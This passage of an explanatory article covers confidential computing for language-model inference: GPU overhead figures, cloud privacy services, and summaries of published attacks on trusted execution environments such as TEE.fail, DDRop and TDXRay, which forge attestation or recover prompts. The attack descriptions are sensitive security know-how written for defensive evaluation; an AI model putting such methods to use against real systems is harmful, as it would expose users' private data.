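The high figure for Qwen3-8B came from the standard version of SGLang. Without protection, the card starts its next calculation while the previous token is still travelling back to the processor. In confidential mode, it had to wait for that transfer to finish. With 64 simultaneous requests, the average time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and the time to the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. A doctor would hardly notice the delay, but the operator would need about 64% more cards to serve the same number of people. Modified software removed nearly all of the slowdown.

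The hospital's Qwen3.8-27B would fit on a single B200, so the Qwen2.5-72B results are the most relevant. The worst result, 6.5%, came from prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. Condensing weeks of notes into one page would take a similarly long input, so the hospital should not count on getting the median result.

When a model runs on several cards, the encrypted links between them add a slowdown that depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 ran 14.4% slower with 256-token answers and about 1% slower with 2,048-token ones. Training on eight cards was 10% to 13% slower, which matters if the hospital also wants to protect its notes during fine-tuning.

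*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 card running Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was highest with short prompts and few simultaneous requests. A small organisation may therefore lose a larger percentage, though it's more likely to have capacity to spare. It might not need a confidential graphics card. In the 2025 experiments, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected processor when Llama 2 7B handled few requests at once, but about the same at 128 simultaneous requests.

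Jin and colleagues considered it impractical to run a whole large model inside a TEE because of memory limits and slow performance. The Blackwell results make that objection much weaker for inference. Asad and Grunseid also ran the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B entirely in confidential mode on eight cards.

### Services that already use it

Customers can rent this protection from large cloud companies. As of September 2025, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were the only two with confidential H100s in full production, according to Chrapek and colleagues. Google pairs the cards with Intel TDX (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Customers can verify the software they chose, but they have to trust the chipmakers' designs and signing keys, and the cloud company's physical security.

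Apple and Google have built consumer services on similar ideas. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses attestation and encrypted connections for requests to Gemini models running on Google's own AI chips.

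Publishing the software lets outsiders look for code that saves or forwards prompts, but they cannot inspect the chips in use or watch the technicians who maintain them. Apple and Google each design chips for their service, write its software and run its machines, so a user depends on one company for all three.

Another limit is that attestation identifies the software on a server but not where the server is. Attested TLS combines attestation with the usual encrypted connection. In a diversion attack, a user's device verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing,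 which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

### Attacks published since autumn 2025

Confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls everything on the server outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the operating system. Researchers have repeatedly broken that protection, sometimes with the help of a small device attached to the server's memory.

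Researchers at KU Leuven used a device that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data in an attack called Battering RAM. Intel servers with older DDR4 memory were vulnerable to this attack and to another called WireTap. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. Its equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier set-up (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

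Chuang and colleagues extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that were officially fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a valid report for software running with no protection. They could also present a report from an NVIDIA card in another computer as their own, and a language-model application they ran outside any TEE passed NVIDIA's attestation check. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

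*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker could need only one brief visit to the machine, to install the researchers' $159 device. The rest of the attack needs only software. The processor can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so the attack can pass off old data as new. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a victim's memory while its attestation remained valid. They also made a rogue machine pass attestation as a trusted one. A stronger Intel memory setting would prevent them from reading the victim's memory but not from forging the attestation.

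Other attacks need no physical access. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered users' prompts from a language model inside Intel TDX. They observed which parts of the encrypted memory the program used while converting the prompt into tokens, without reading the contents. One recording of this activity was enough to recover a prompt reliably. A confidential graphics card does not prevent this, because the processor converts the prompt before the card starts work.

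All three generations of Intel server processor that the researchers tested were vulnerable. In November 2025 they warned Intel and companies that say they use such hardware to keep AI prompts private, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Anthropic. They also rewrote the conversion step to hide the pattern, and found the slowdown acceptable for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary.

AMD's SEV-SNP has been broken by a series of attacks that need only software. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware described one called Fabricked, which worked every time. The research project behind Fabricked published *Mior* in September 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on the older EPYC Milan processors, and *SKYFALL* describes one that takes data left in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

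| Attack | Affected system | Physical access | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | Yes | Secrecy of protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD | Yes | Secrecy on both; attestation on Intel, and on NVIDIA cards attached to it |
| DDRop | Intel; also interferes with AMD machines | One visit | Secrecy and attestation on Intel |
| TDXRay | Intel | None | Secrecy of prompts |
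| Fabricked | AMD | None | Secrecy, protection from changes, attestation |
| *Mior* | AMD | None | Secrecy, protection from changes, attestation |
| EPYC Milan attack | AMD, older processors | None | Secrecy of the root secret behind attestation |
| *SKYFALL* | AMD | None | Secrecy of data from protected machines |

None of these research demonstrations involved stealing a real customer's model. They show that each guarantee can fail, but not how often criminals or cloud employees have exploited the flaws.

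### Whether the operator counts as an attacker

Chipmakers exclude most physical attacks from the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies responded similarly to Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix that flaw.

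The underlying weakness is that the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that changing this requires new hardware. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack. The server version lacks that protection so that it can handle up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues.

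The chipmakers also treat TDXRay as out of scope, although it needs no physical access. Intel explicitly excludes such side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* does the same for AMD products and advises developers to write software that does not reveal secrets through its timing. This leaves the problem to developers of serving software such as vLLM. However, AMD has partly addressed one out-of-scope attack, the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, with updates in December 2025.

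The exclusion is defensible. *TEE Anchor* notes that a server in a guarded data centre is harder to reach with a device than one in somebody's home. Other tenants and intruders who have broken in only over the network cannot open the server's case.

The argument for excluding physical attacks is much weaker if the attacker is the cloud company, which owns the building and decides who may open a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a device could also get into a server through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or an order from the authorities. Customers use confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust the operator, and Chrapek and colleagues explicitly include the cloud company among the possible attackers. If physical attacks are excluded, those customers have to trust the operator again, at least not to tamper with the hardware.

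Guards in the hospital's data centre also cannot protect keys held elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel attestation key to sign false reports on any processor. An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key in private and use the key to make an unprotected machine look genuine. If the hospital accepts any valid Intel signature, it might send its decryption key to that machine.

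Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors, or machines whose location someone has verified. Some operators of decentralised networks, which anyone's computer may be able to join, are adding these checks. The hospital could ask its cloud provider for a list of approved processors and release its key only to those, but it would then have to trust whoever compiled the list.

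For a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, the protection is probably still worth a slowdown of a few percent. An administrator who could otherwise read the notes with ordinary tools would need to exploit an unpatched flaw or place a device in the right server. But the hospital should not accept a provider it otherwise distrusts just because the attestation is valid.

### What lies outside the guarantee

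A TEE protects whatever the customer puts in it, including a backdoored model. It does not prevent distillation, because the attacker needs only the model's normal outputs.

Flaws in the measured software remain too. If the hospital loads a version of vLLM with a security hole, the measurement will match, but an outsider can still exploit the hole. Each update changes the measurement, so the hospital has to calculate a new expected value and stop accepting the old one. Otherwise the cloud provider could start the outdated version, and the hospital would release the key to that version.

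The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages and can switch the machine off. Anything the software writes outside the TEE, such as a log, needs its own encryption.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor with readable data. The hospital would encrypt a note, the provider would calculate on the encrypted text without decrypting it, and only the hospital could read the result. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times, with minutes needed for a small network to recognise a handwritten digit. If a summary normally takes 10 seconds, a slowdown of that size would mean:

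10 seconds × 10,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A TEE with a 10% overhead would take about 11 seconds. The figure of 10,000 comes from older work on much smaller networks, so the result is only a rough estimate for a modern language model. Homomorphic encryption alone also does not show that the provider ran the right calculation. Secure multiparty computation, which divides a calculation among several parties so that none sees all the data, has similar practical problems.

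Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the provider ran the right calculation, but they are very slow and do not hide the prompt from a provider that runs the model in the ordinary way.
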